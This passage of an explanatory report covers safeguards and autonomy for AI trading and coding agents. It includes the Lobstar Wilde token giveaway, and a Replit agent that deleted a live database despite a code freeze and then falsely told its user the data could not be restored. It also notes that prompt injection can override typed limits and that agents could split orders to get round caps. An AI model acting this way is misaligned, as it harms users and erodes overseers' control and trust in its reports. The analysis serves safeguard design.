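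Robinhood first let agents trade only stocks and has since added options and crypto. According to Finder, agents can't trade futures, combine several options in one order, or transfer, stake or lend crypto. Robinhood's limit on trade size is less certain than Coinbase's caps. Roberts describes it as one of the safeguards in Robinhood Agents, but the product page, Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, presents only the dedicated account and trade approvals as controls. So it is unclear whether Robinhood's servers enforce the size limit or the agent only receives it as an instruction.

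### Keys that work only for certain transactions

On a blockchain, a user can set similar limits without a broker or an exchange. In this arrangement, which Alqithami calls delegated execution, the money stays in a smart-contract wallet and the agent gets a restricted key, often called a session key.

Suppose such a wallet holds $5,000 in USDC, a token designed to stay worth one dollar. The owner uses the main private key to register a second key and its rules with the contract. The second key may only exchange USDC for ether, at one named trading venue, for at most $200 per trade and $1,000 per day, until the end of the month. The agent's software holds only this second key.

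When the agent decides to trade, its software signs a request with the restricted key and sends it to the contract. The contract checks the signature and the expiry date, then the venue, the type of action and the amount, and adds the amount to the day's running total. The trade goes ahead only if every check passes. Otherwise the money stays in the wallet, though the attempt may still cost a network fee. Anyone who steals the restricted key can do only what the agent could, and the owner can cancel the key early with another transaction.

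The rules need to cover the terms of the trade as well as its size. A contract that checks only the amount would let the agent swap $200 of USDC for $5 of ether, unless another rule sets a minimum amount to be received. Token permissions can leave a larger gap, because a token owner on Ethereum can authorise another contract to withdraw tokens later, and a cap that counts only direct transfers might miss that authorisation. Dollar limits on assets other than USDC also require a source of prices, and a wrong price would make the limit higher or lower than the user intended.

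Some companies offer comparable limits on wallets they help to run. Circle's *How-to* on spending policies describes transfer limits and lists of permitted or forbidden addresses for an agent's USDC. Coinbase has a separate agent wallet in which the user caps spending per payment and per session, and the agent can pay only for certain online services. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* describes the most detailed limits, which let a company cap each transaction, limit the rate of spending, restrict recipients and require a person's approval above a certain amount. Fireblocks, which provides wallets to businesses, enforces these rules itself, so they hold even if an intruder takes over the computer running the agent. It also advises customers to keep the agent's balance small.

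### Limits inside and outside the model

A user can also type "never spend more than $200 on one trade" into the chat. This instruction is text in the model's prompt, so it works only if the model follows it. The model may misread it, lose it when the harness summarises a long history, or follow a prompt injection that contradicts it. A cap on Coinbase's servers doesn't depend on the model, because the server refuses any order above a stored value. According to Coinbase's documentation, a research budget for market data that the user gives the agent in an instruction is likewise not a limit the server enforces.

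Murr's own use of the product shows how a spending limit can depend on the agent following instructions. He told The Block that his agent runs weekly to keep his portfolio at its target allocation. It also reads the news, and if it finds something interesting, it can "throw $10 into it". A cap of $10 per order would enforce that limit, but it would probably also block the larger orders needed for rebalancing. Coinbase's server can check an order's value but not the reason for it, so it can't apply one cap to rebalancing and another to speculation. Murr could instead put the speculative money in a separate portfolio and give a second agent access to it.

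Different parties enforce the various limits, and each limit can fail in its own way:

| Limit | Who or what enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | The model, by following it | Misreading, lost history or prompt injection |
| Approval in the chat | The AI assistant, by asking | The assistant doesn't ask, or the user approves carelessly |
| Caps on orders | The exchange's servers | The user never sets them, or someone gets into the user's settings |
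| Balance of a separate account | The broker or exchange | Borrowing, or derivatives that can lose more than their cost |
| Restricted key | The blockchain network, by running the wallet's contract | A bug in the contract or a gap in its rules |

A limit set outside the model works only if the agent has no other way to change it. Coinbase gives agents a tool to read the caps but none to raise them. However, an agent that also controls a web browser might be able to open the settings page if the user is already logged in. The user would then have unintentionally given the agent control of its own limits.

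Even when a cap is perfectly enforced, an agent can still make a bad trade within it. In Coinbase's tests, weaker models sometimes ordered the wrong product, such as ether priced in dollars instead of ether priced in USDC. A $200 cap would allow a $50 purchase of either product, so it limits only how much money goes into the mistake.

### How much the user can lose

For an agent that only buys assets, using money already in the account, the limits imply a simple bound on the loss. Let B be the account balance and c the cap per trade. Let r be the most trades the agent makes in an hour, and h the number of hours until someone notices a problem and stops it. A purchase can at worst become worthless, so each trade loses at most c. The agent makes at most r × h trades before somebody stops it, and those trades together lose at most c × r × h. The agent also can't spend money the account doesn't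 hold. The loss is therefore at most the smaller of the two amounts:

loss ≤ min(B, c × r × h)

With $5,000 in the account, a $200 cap per trade and six trades an hour, an agent can put up to $1,200 at risk every hour. If the user notices a problem after three hours, up to $3,600 is exposed. After eight hours, the most the user can lose is the full $5,000, which the agent would have spent after 25 trades, or about four hours and ten minutes.

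A cap on the total value of orders in 24 hours also limits losses. With a $1,000 cap, the agent can lose at most $1,000 in the first day, however many trades it makes. The table compares four settings for the same $5,000 account.

| Settings | Noticed after 1 hour | After 3 hours | After 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 cap, 6 trades an hour | $1,200 | $3,600 | $5,000 |
| $50 cap, 6 trades an hour | $300 | $900 | $2,400 |
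| $200 cap, 60 trades an hour | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $200 cap, 6 trades an hour, $1,000 per 24 hours | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, the terms for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, allowed automated tasks to run as often as every minute and to place one or more trades each time, so sixty trades an hour is a realistic rate. The terms for customers may differ. At one trade a minute, an agent with a $200 cap per trade could spend $5,000 in 25 minutes.

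A cap on each trade also does little if the agent can split a large order. After Coinbase refuses a $1,000 purchase under a $200 cap, the agent can make five $200 purchases instead, and the error message includes the remaining limit. The Coinbase documentation describes caps on the value of orders but none on their number. Unless the user also sets the 24-hour cap, which limits the total, the per-order cap only slows the agent by an unknown amount that depends on how often it places orders.

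The other uncertain quantity is h. Robinhood's notifications could reduce it to a few minutes if the user is awake and reads them, but they arrive after the trade. Overnight, the agent in the first row would send 25 notifications and empty the account's cash before the user woke up. Even during the day, a user who has received hundreds of routine notifications may stop reading them, just as people stop reading permission prompts. The time h also runs until the agent stops, and under Robinhood's employee terms, turning the agent off did not cancel orders it had already submitted.

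Most mistakes would cost much less than the bound. If the agent spends $3,600 on shares of large companies at the market price and they fall 5%, the user loses $180 plus any fees. A total loss is more plausible with a little-known token that nobody wants to buy back, or with an option, which gives its owner the right to trade an asset at a fixed price until a certain date. If the asset's price never makes that right worth using, the buyer loses everything paid for the option.

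The bound can also be slightly too low. Coinbase values an order when the agent submits it and leaves out fees, so a purchase at the market price can cost a little more than the cap. The agent can avoid most of this excess by stating the exact dollar amount to spend. The formula also covers only losses on new purchases. If the account already holds bitcoin, the price can fall without any trade, or the agent can sell just before the price rises.

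These limits matter all the more because both Robinhood and Coinbase hold the user responsible for the agent's trades.

### Borrowing, derivatives and the main balance

The bound depends on each trade losing no more than the agent pays for it, which stops being true once the agent borrows. Suppose a user has $5,000 and the agent borrows another $5,000 to buy $10,000 of a stock. If the stock falls by 60%, the shares are worth $4,000 and the user still owes $5,000. The user has lost $6,000, which is $1,000 more than the account contained. Robinhood's employee terms contain this warning for agent accounts opened as margin accounts, which let customers trade with borrowed money.

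Futures have a similar effect. A futures contract commits its holder to a price for an asset at a later date, and the holder puts down only part of the contract's value as a deposit. If a $1,000 deposit supports a $10,000 contract, a 10% fall in price wipes out the deposit. A 15% fall costs $1,500, unless the exchange closes the contract first. Exchanges try to do this before the deposit runs out, but sometimes the price falls too quickly. A trader who has bet on a falling price can lose even more, because a price can rise without limit.

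Robinhood's agents can now trade options. This is less of a problem if they only buy them, since a buyer can lose no more than the purchase price. Robinhood warns on its product page that certain complex option strategies, such as combinations of several options, can lose more than the original investment. Finder reports that agents can't place those combinations.

Coinbase's rules make it riskier to let an agent trade futures. An agent can trade US futures only in the user's main portfolio, because isolated portfolios allow only spot crypto. Users who want an agent to trade futures therefore have to give up the separate balance, even though a single futures trade can lose more than its deposit. Coinbase's caps apply to new futures orders but not to closing a position. This exemption is sensible because a cap could otherwise trap the user in a losing contract, but it also means that an agent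 could mistakenly close every position at the worst time.

Access to the main balance loosens the limit on exposure even if the agent makes only ordinary purchases. Suppose the user has $60,000 in the main account and keeps the $200 cap and six trades an hour. The exposure after eight hours is the full $9,600, whereas the separate account would have limited it to $5,000. If the user goes away for a long weekend, the agent could spend all $60,000 in 50 hours, or in a single order if there were no caps.

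An agent with an isolated portfolio can also sometimes spend money held outside it. Coinbase's caps don't cover transfers between a user's own portfolios, so an agent with permission to transfer money from a second portfolio could refill the first. B in the formula would then be the sum of both. Payments for market data come from the user's ordinary USDC balance and can't be reversed. An agent that paid the $5 maximum every ten minutes would spend $240 in eight hours, though Coinbase notes that additional spending controls may apply.

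A user who wants the simple bound to hold should therefore keep the agent in a separate account without borrowing or derivatives, set a 24-hour cap, and give it no access to other portfolios. Coinbase recommends creating a separate portfolio and funding it only with money the user is willing to risk.

### Between approver and observer

Robinhood's and Coinbase's products don't fit a single level on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale, partly because the user can choose how much to delegate. SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026) gives three examples. The user can ask for a single recommendation, have the agent make one trade a day for a week, or give it an investment thesis and leave it to run a strategy alone. The user is an operator (level 1) in the first case and close to an observer (level 5) in the last.

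An agent's autonomy can also depend on which AI assistant the user connects, even when the account, caps and instruction are the same. In Coinbase's tests, Claude showed a preview and asked for confirmation before it placed an order, while ChatGPT placed the order immediately.

Fixing the settings doesn't fully solve the problem. With Robinhood's trade approvals on, a user whose agent devises the trades is an approver, level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. With approvals off, the agent doesn't have to ask about any trade, however serious its consequences, so the user is no longer an approver. A cap doesn't change this, because an order above it fails rather than going to the user for approval.

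Yet the user isn't quite an observer either. Besides switching the agent off, a Robinhood or Coinbase customer can change the strategy, add or remove money, and tell the agent to sell what it has just bought. The closest description is an unattended agent that operates at level 5 for each trade, within a plan and a budget that the user still controls.

An agent with $50 and one with $50,000 have the same level of autonomy if neither has to ask before trading. The level also depends on the user's habits. A customer who revises the strategy every morning is still planning with the agent, while one who leaves the same instructions running for a month without opening the app is, in practice, an observer.

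## Agents that hold their own wallet and run unattended

A broker or an exchange holds the customer's money, so it can refuse an agent's order. Some developers instead give an agent its own crypto wallet. The agent can then send money to any address on the blockchain at any hour, and unless the developer has added a limit, no person or company checks a transfer before it becomes final.

### A timer in place of a user

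A language model does nothing until it receives a prompt, so an agent that runs all day needs something to keep prompting it. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, uses a timer. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Heartbeat*, the timer prompts the agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, and runs around the clock unless the owner sets active hours. Hermes, another agent program, accepts intervals as short as a minute, according to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*.

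At each wake-up, OpenClaw prompts the model to read a checklist file, if there is one, and follow it. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a set code, which OpenClaw discards. The checklist is an ordinary text file, and the owner can ask the agent to keep it up to date, in which case the agent writes some of its own instructions.

Suppose the checklist says to keep a $10,000 portfolio half in bitcoin and half in dollars, and the split drifts to 60/40 overnight. At 3 a.m. the timer starts the agent, and the model decides to sell $1,000 of bitcoin. The wallet software signs the transaction and submits it. The harness never waits for a person, so on a fast blockchain only a few seconds may pass between the model's decision and a final transaction.

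By default, OpenClaw doesn't forward messages from these wake-ups to the owner's chat app, so the owner may hear nothing about them. If an agent goes silent, the owner has to check whether it crashed or just had little to do overnight.

### Memory in the conversation and in files

An agent that runs for weeks has to remember what it has done and what it owns. Its most detailed memory is the current conversation, which includes any balance the agent has looked up but lasts only as long as the session.

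According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what the agent has saved to disk. OpenClaw loads a file of long-term facts and decisions at the start of every session, along with recent daily notes, and the agent can search older notes. If the long-term file grows too large, OpenClaw keeps the whole file but gives the model a shortened copy. Coding agents work in much the same way. Each Claude Code session starts without the previous conversation and relies on files of instructions and notes, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*.

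A fact moves from the conversation to the files only if the agent writes it down. Before OpenClaw replaces a long conversation with a summary, it runs a hidden turn that prompts the model to save anything important. This depends on the model identifying what is important, and the hidden turn does not run if the session crashes first.

Some owners depend on the files even more because they use an OpenClaw setting that starts a new session at every wake-up. The agent then begins without any conversation history up to 48 times a day, but the owner pays for the model to read far less text.

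A limit saved in an agent's memory is no firmer than one typed into the chat. OpenClaw warns that memory "does not enforce policy" and directs owners to its approval settings and restricted environments for firm controls.

### Who holds the private key

Control of the money in an agent's "own" wallet depends on who can use the private key, and developers arrange that access in three main ways.

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to keep the wallet's key on the computer that runs the agent. The developer can use the same key to move the money elsewhere and can change or stop the agent's software, but nobody else can intervene. Anyone who breaks into the computer can take the key. If the agent can read the key file, it might also reveal the key by mistake.

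Alternatively, a service such as Fireblocks can hold the key and refuse to sign anything that breaks the owner's rules. If the agent goes wrong, the owner can ask the service to stop signing. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes such wallets as one of the few points where someone can control crypto payments, which is why regulators often require the companies behind them to identify their customers. The owner has to trust the service, since it could also freeze the wallet against the owner's wishes or go offline during a market crash.

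A variation divides the power to sign among several parties, which Alqithami describes as a defence against the theft of a single key. If every signature requires both the owner and the service, either can veto a transfer, but the agent no longer runs unattended.

The third arrangement puts the key in protected hardware, usually a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed-off part of a processor whose contents even the computer's operator can't read or alter. The agent's program can generate the key there and never release it. The hardware can also prove to outsiders which program it is running, so people who deal with the agent can check that its developer isn't secretly signing trades. Marino and Juels cite a partnership between ElizaOS, a framework for building agents, and Oasis, a blockchain network that uses such hardware. The partnership lets developers deploy agents this way.

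How much control the developer keeps depends on the agent's program. The developer can still intervene if the program includes a withdrawal function or a way to update it. Otherwise, the developer can only turn off the machine, which may strand the money and may not stop the agent if copies are running on other people's machines.

| Where the key is | Who can block the agent's next transfer | Who can move the money to safety |
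|---|---|---|
| On the developer's computer | The developer | The developer |
| With a service | The service, or the owner through the service | The owner, if the service cooperates |
| In protected hardware | Whoever can update the program or shut down every machine that runs it | Nobody, unless the program allows it |

A few outsiders have some power under all three arrangements. Marino and Juels note that issuers of stablecoins such as USDC can freeze the coins, and that exchanges can stop people from converting crypto into cash. These measures can trap money at an address that someone has identified as suspicious, but an issuer or exchange will rarely know about a mistaken gift in time.

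### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal (also known as Terminal of Truths), the first famous agent with a fortune, had little control over it. The researcher Andy Ayrey connected this experimental language model to an X account, where it had "limited autonomy" to post, according to Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. In response to its posts, somebody created Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a memecoin, which is a token whose value comes mostly from jokes and attention. The wallet associated with the agent held some GOAT, and the price rose so fast that the agent became a millionaire on 20 October 2024 (Lazar, 2024, *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*).

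On the same day, the agent misspelled "groups" in a post. Some GOAT holders sold because they took the typo as evidence that a person was writing the posts, and the token fell by nearly 60%, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. Ayrey answered that Truth Terminal wrote all its own posts but that he controlled its wallet, which he planned to transfer to a legal entity. The agent could therefore post freely but could not spend money itself, which readers of headlines about an AI millionaire could easily miss.

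### Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave his OpenClaw agent a wallet holding $50,000, a Twitter account and access to token-trading services, and told it to be itself and have fun. For weeks before that, the agent had been able to read and write but had no access to money and could talk only to Pash, who got bored with it. The agent took the name Lobstar Wilde. The best source is Pash's own account, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash.

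Pash had announced his plan for the agent on X on 20 February. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the agent was to turn the $50,000 into $1 million, and Pash told it to make no mistakes.

Within hours the agent had thousands of followers. Strangers created a memecoin called LOBSTAR on Solana, a blockchain whose main currency is SOL. They arranged for trading fees to go to the agent's wallet and gave it 5% of all the tokens, so the wallet soon contained a large asset that neither Pash nor the agent had bought. When people begged for money in replies to its posts, the agent would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send the tokens to one of them, and write a mocking post about it.

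On Sunday, 22 February, Pash woke up to find that the agent had done nothing for more than six hours. At OpenClaw's current default interval, that would be about twelve missed wake-ups. When he messaged the agent on Telegram, he got an error. At some point, for reasons Pash never discovered, the model had requested a tool using a name longer than 200 characters, the model provider's limit. The faulty request was now part of the conversation, and because the harness sends the whole conversation every time, the provider rejected every new message too.

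Pash tried to have OpenClaw summarise the conversation, but the model also has to read the conversation to summarise it, so the attempt failed with the same error. The reminder to save important facts had never run, because the session had crashed before it was long enough to need a summary. He had to start a new session.

The new session loaded the agent's files, including its personality, tools and notes. Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It learned from these that it bought tokens for beggars and mocked them, and within minutes it was behaving as before. But it did not learn that the wallet already held millions of LOBSTAR tokens. According to Pash, the agent had never written this in a file because it didn't seem necessary.

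Then a user called "treasure David" asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of LOBSTAR and checked its balance only after the purchase. The wallet held about 52 million tokens. The agent mistook this for the amount it had just bought and sent all of it.

The agent didn't need to remember its balance, although Pash concentrates on the lost memory. Solana keeps a public record of every wallet's holdings and incoming transfers, which the agent could have looked up at any time. Even if the reminder had run and the agent had noted its holdings, the note would have been out of date after the next trade. A trading agent is safer if it reads its balance from the blockchain each time and uses its notes for what the blockchain doesn't record, such as why it owns a token.

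### Was it a misplaced decimal point?

Early reports offered the simpler explanation that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent 52,439,000, according to *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026). This explanation has some appeal because 52,439 tokens would have been worth between $250 and $440, depending on the valuation used, which is close to the intended gift.

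However, the reports also agree that the agent sent its entire holding. An error of three decimal places would have matched the wallet's balance only by coincidence. Pash's account explains the match, because in it the agent mistook its whole balance for the amount it had purchased.

The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, gives a third cause. According to its AI-generated summary, the agent misinterpreted the request. By Pash's account, however, the agent understood the request well enough to buy about the right amount and made its mistake afterwards.

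*AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile to X sad story* (Godbole, 2026) reports that some people on X suspected a publicity stunt. One of them pointed out that the recipient sold quickly and moved the proceeds to a wallet that already held $50,000. Blockchain records confirm the transfer and the sale, but not whether the transfer was a mistake. The evidence for a mistake comes from Pash, whose agent earned fees whenever people traded the token. His explanation is the most likely one because it is detailed and fits how OpenClaw works, but no outsider has confirmed it from the agent's logs.

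### What the mistake cost

Press reports put the value of the gift at between $250,000 and $450,000. Sikder uses the lower figure, and the agent wrote of "a quarter million dollars". The transaction it posted showed $441,788, which Godbole and Pash round up to $450,000. All of these are paper values, the number of tokens multiplied by a recent price, though no one could have sold 52 million tokens at that price.

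The recipient reportedly got about $40,000 for the tokens, or 9% of the $441,788. SolanaFloor reports that he sold all of them within about 15 minutes, but Sikder's wording could mean that he sold only some. Both attribute the low proceeds to a lack of buyers.

A simple example shows how a large sale can bring in so little. Many new tokens trade against a pool that contains some of the token and some money. A common rule keeps the product of the two amounts constant, so each token sold into the pool lowers the price of the next. If the pool holds x tokens and y dollars, a person who sells s tokens receives, ignoring fees,

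y × s / (x + s)

A hypothetical pool holds 5 million tokens and $42,000. At $0.0084 per token, 52.4 million tokens are worth $440,000 on paper, but selling them all to the pool brings in about $38,000. The pool can't pay out more than the $42,000 it contains, however many tokens are sold.

The agent's loss was also smaller than the headlines suggested. It had received most of the tokens for free, and it would have faced the same shortage of buyers if it had tried to sell them. The publicity then increased trading, which earned the agent more fees. By the end of the day, according to Pash, the wallet held more than $300,000, six times what he had put in. An agent that gave away $450,000 in bitcoin would have lost close to the full amount, because bitcoin is easy to sell near its market price, and the agent wouldn't have earned any fees from the blunder.

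LOBSTAR is a memecoin worth about $11 million in total. Godbole reports that it rose 32% in the 24 hours to Monday morning, and SolanaFloor later valued the tokens the agent had given away at almost $550,000. The current version of the paper by Marino and Juels mistakenly attributes the 32% rise to SOL.

### The check that was missing

The agent would have prevented the loss if it had checked its balance before the purchase as well as after, then sent only the difference. At the price implied by the posted transaction, $300 bought roughly 36,000 tokens. The agent could also have read the number of tokens received from the purchase record.

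Either check works only if the model carries it out every time. By his own account, Pash knew that an agent should check its balance before and after a transaction, but the software didn't require it. An instruction to check could disappear in a crash as easily as the balance did, unless somebody had saved the instruction in a file.

The best single check would have been a limit on the value of each transfer, enforced by the wallet or a signing service instead of the model. The agent's gifts were worth a few hundred dollars, so a $1,000 limit would have allowed all of them and blocked a transfer of $441,788. It would have worked whether the cause was a lost memory, a misplaced decimal point or a trick by an outsider. But the limit would have had to cover every token in the wallet, because one that applied only to SOL would have let the LOBSTAR through. A two-day-old memecoin may not have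 a reliable price, so a wallet could block transfers of any token it can't value, or require the owner's approval to send more than, say, 10% of any holding.

A Coinbase customer with an isolated portfolio can limit losses by keeping a small balance in it. Pash put only $50,000 in his agent's wallet, but that didn't limit how much the agent could give away, because anyone can send tokens to a blockchain address without permission. Within days, strangers had multiplied the paper value of the wallet's contents.

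Requiring Pash's approval might also have prevented the gift. He was awake and had just been talking to the agent, and a message saying "Send 52 million LOBSTAR, worth $441,788, to treasure David?" would have been hard to misread. The software never prompted him. Lobstar Wilde was unattended in this respect, but it wasn't strictly at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user can influence an agent only through an off-switch. Pash could message it, restart it, edit its files and tell it what to do next. He did several of these things that morning, and his instruction to resume its old habits led directly to the gift.

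### The database deletion at Replit

In July 2025, a coding agent made a comparable mistake that its user was able to undo. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit, an online programming service. He posted about the project on X as he worked. More than a week in, he declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent nevertheless deleted the application's live database, which contained records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

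Lemkin was in close contact with the agent and had explicitly ordered a freeze. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent still had permission to change the live database. Nothing outside the model enforced the freeze, as was also true of the order to Lobstar Wilde to make no mistakes.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data, which is a reason to check recovery options independently of the agent after an accident.

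Recovery was possible because Replit controlled the database and had kept earlier versions of it. Restoring a backup can still lose later changes, and it can't undo effects outside the database, such as a sent email. Solana's computers also keep a complete history, but no company can use it to put the tokens back. Pash could only have asked treasure David to return them, and treasure David reportedly sold them within about 15 minutes.

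Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change code. The separation narrows the agent's permissions, so an agent that ignores a freeze during development should only be able to damage test data.

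## How much autonomy deployed agents really have

The agent Lobstar Wilde could send tokens without asking anyone, but its owner restarted it and gave it new instructions on the morning of its mistake. Many agents marketed as autonomous are harder to classify, because outsiders can't see who approves their actions.

Lassiter and Bent find that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which don't measure how much an agent does alone. Researchers have therefore tried reading agents' code, testing how much help the agents need, and observing them in use.

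### Reading the code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) graded ten applications without running them. All ten use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, in which many of a developer's choices are settings in the code. One setting determines whether an agent consults a person after every step, only about when to stop, or never. Others determine whether the agent can run any code it writes and whether a container isolates it from the rest of the computer. Three researchers graded each application low, middle or high on five such features.

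Seven of the ten applications never consult a person, and eight can run arbitrary code. GPT-Academic can run arbitrary code and has access to the internet and the user's computer, but it asks for input at every step, so it has little autonomy despite its broad permissions.

The method costs little and doesn't require running a dangerous agent, but the settings it relies on can be misleading. AutoGen's "always" option sounds as if it keeps a human in the loop, yet the agent may continue after a delay if the developer has added an automatic reply. Applications with several agents are even harder to grade. Cihon and colleagues describe two, Dream Team and GraphRAG, in which one agent waits for a person while the agents that carry out the work do not. The researchers nevertheless grade Dream Team as never consulting a person and GraphRAG as always doing so.

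The graders' overall agreement was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement about which actions an application could take was lower, at 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools that AutoGen's settings don't show.

### Testing how much help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't show how an agent and its user interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a user stands by while the agent works through a set of tasks. The evaluator chooses a success rate the agent must reach. In the first round the user does nothing, and an agent that reaches the target is at level 5. If it falls short, the user may approve or reject its actions in the next round, which corresponds to level 4. If it falls short again, the user gives advice as a consultant, and so on down the scale. The agent's level is the one at which it first reaches the target,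 according to a log of what the user did.

Suppose a trading agent must rebalance at least 90 of 100 portfolios correctly. It gets 70 right alone, 85 when a user can veto its trades, and 94 when it can also ask about the user's preferences. That makes it a level 3 agent. The same agent would be at level 4 if the target were 80, and at level 5 if the target were 70.

The test also doesn't distinguish between two reasons for failing. An agent that stops to ask for permission fails the first round because nobody answers, while an agent that never asks may fail because it makes bad trades. Both are graded below level 5, but only the first was designed to involve its user, and an owner can leave the second running unattended whatever its grade. The result is therefore best read as a measure of how much help an agent needs, which may be more than the help it receives.

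Feng and colleagues want to use such tests to issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent can operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. To get one, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. An outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit evaluator, would then run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case.

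Other developers and their agents could read the certificate before working with the agent. This would help them build teams of agents, since a team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of only level 5 agents might hardly communicate and be hard to steer.

Certificates of an agent's autonomy level are hard to apply to products whose users choose the level. In Coinbase's tests, Claude asked before placing an order and ChatGPT did not, so a certificate would have to cover each pairing of assistant and account. A certificate for Claude Code's most autonomous setting would be accurate, but it wouldn't show how a particular user runs it.

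### What companies document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of a public catalogue, covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It records 45 pieces of information about each agent, including where it falls on Feng's scale. Chat assistants mostly operate at levels 1 to 3 and wait for the next prompt after each set of actions. Agents that control a web browser reach levels 4 and 5. On business platforms, an employee designs the agent step by step at level 1 or 2, and the finished agent then runs at levels 3 to 5 whenever an email arrives or a database changes.

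A single product can also cover most of the scale. ChatGPT Agent ranges from level 2 to level 4. Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests in the same chat window will lead to real actions. HubSpot's business agents require approval by default, but those that start automatically can run without approval.

These grades come from documents, websites and some demonstrations, not from systematic tests of the agents' behaviour. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments, and 23 of the products are entirely closed source, so outsiders can't inspect their code. The catalogue can't be used to estimate what share of all agents is highly autonomous, because it includes only agents at level 2 or above. It also leaves out specialised agents, which excludes most of those built only for trading. The AI Agent Index website lists 13 agents with "frontier levels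 of autonomy", and safety evaluations of the agent itself have been published for four of them.

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), who also worked on the code-inspection study, looked at agents' tools instead. The study collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol, the standard Robinhood and Coinbase use to connect agents. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending crypto, grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Tools that only read or analyse data made up the rest.

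This is good evidence that agents' permissions have widened, but weaker evidence about their autonomy, which Stein attributes to how a system is configured rather than to its tools. Stein also estimated tool use from downloads, which may include tools that were never run.

### What Claude Code users do

An AI company can see much more of how its agents are used. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), from Anthropic, combines Claude Code sessions with a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public interface that other companies use to build agents on Claude. Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but nearly all of them involve programming. The public interface covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic could examine only one tool call at a time.

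The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, measured from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then became somewhat shorter.

Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, in which the agent never waits for permission, in roughly 20% of sessions. That share rose to over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

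Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving each step to watching for trouble. The news site The Decoder emphasized instead that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers. A user who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while a user on auto-approval has to interrupt. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore replace refusals, and the rates don't show which group catches more errors.

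About 32% of user interruptions gave Claude missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step alone. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude therefore started some of the checking itself, although Anthropic acknowledges that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

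The experienced users were an unusual group. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. People who disliked working with the agent had probably left long before reaching 750 sessions, so the comparison doesn't show that a typical new user would come to behave the same way.

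Anthropic also sees a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic concedes that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's estimate is based on how long a person would need, and a fast agent could do five hours of human work in 42 minutes. Anthropic has better evidence from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic sells access to these models, so it has an interest in people delegating more to them.

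The auto-approval rates are probably out of date. Claude Code asked for approval by default when they were measured, but recent versions start in Auto mode. Auto mode doesn't approve everything, but many new users now begin without approving each step themselves. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, running to April 2026, and reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, though this doesn't show how closely they were watching it.

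### A million tool calls

For the public interface, Anthropic had Claude read each sampled tool call in context and judge whether a person was involved and what safeguards applied. About 73% of the calls appeared to involve a person in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible.

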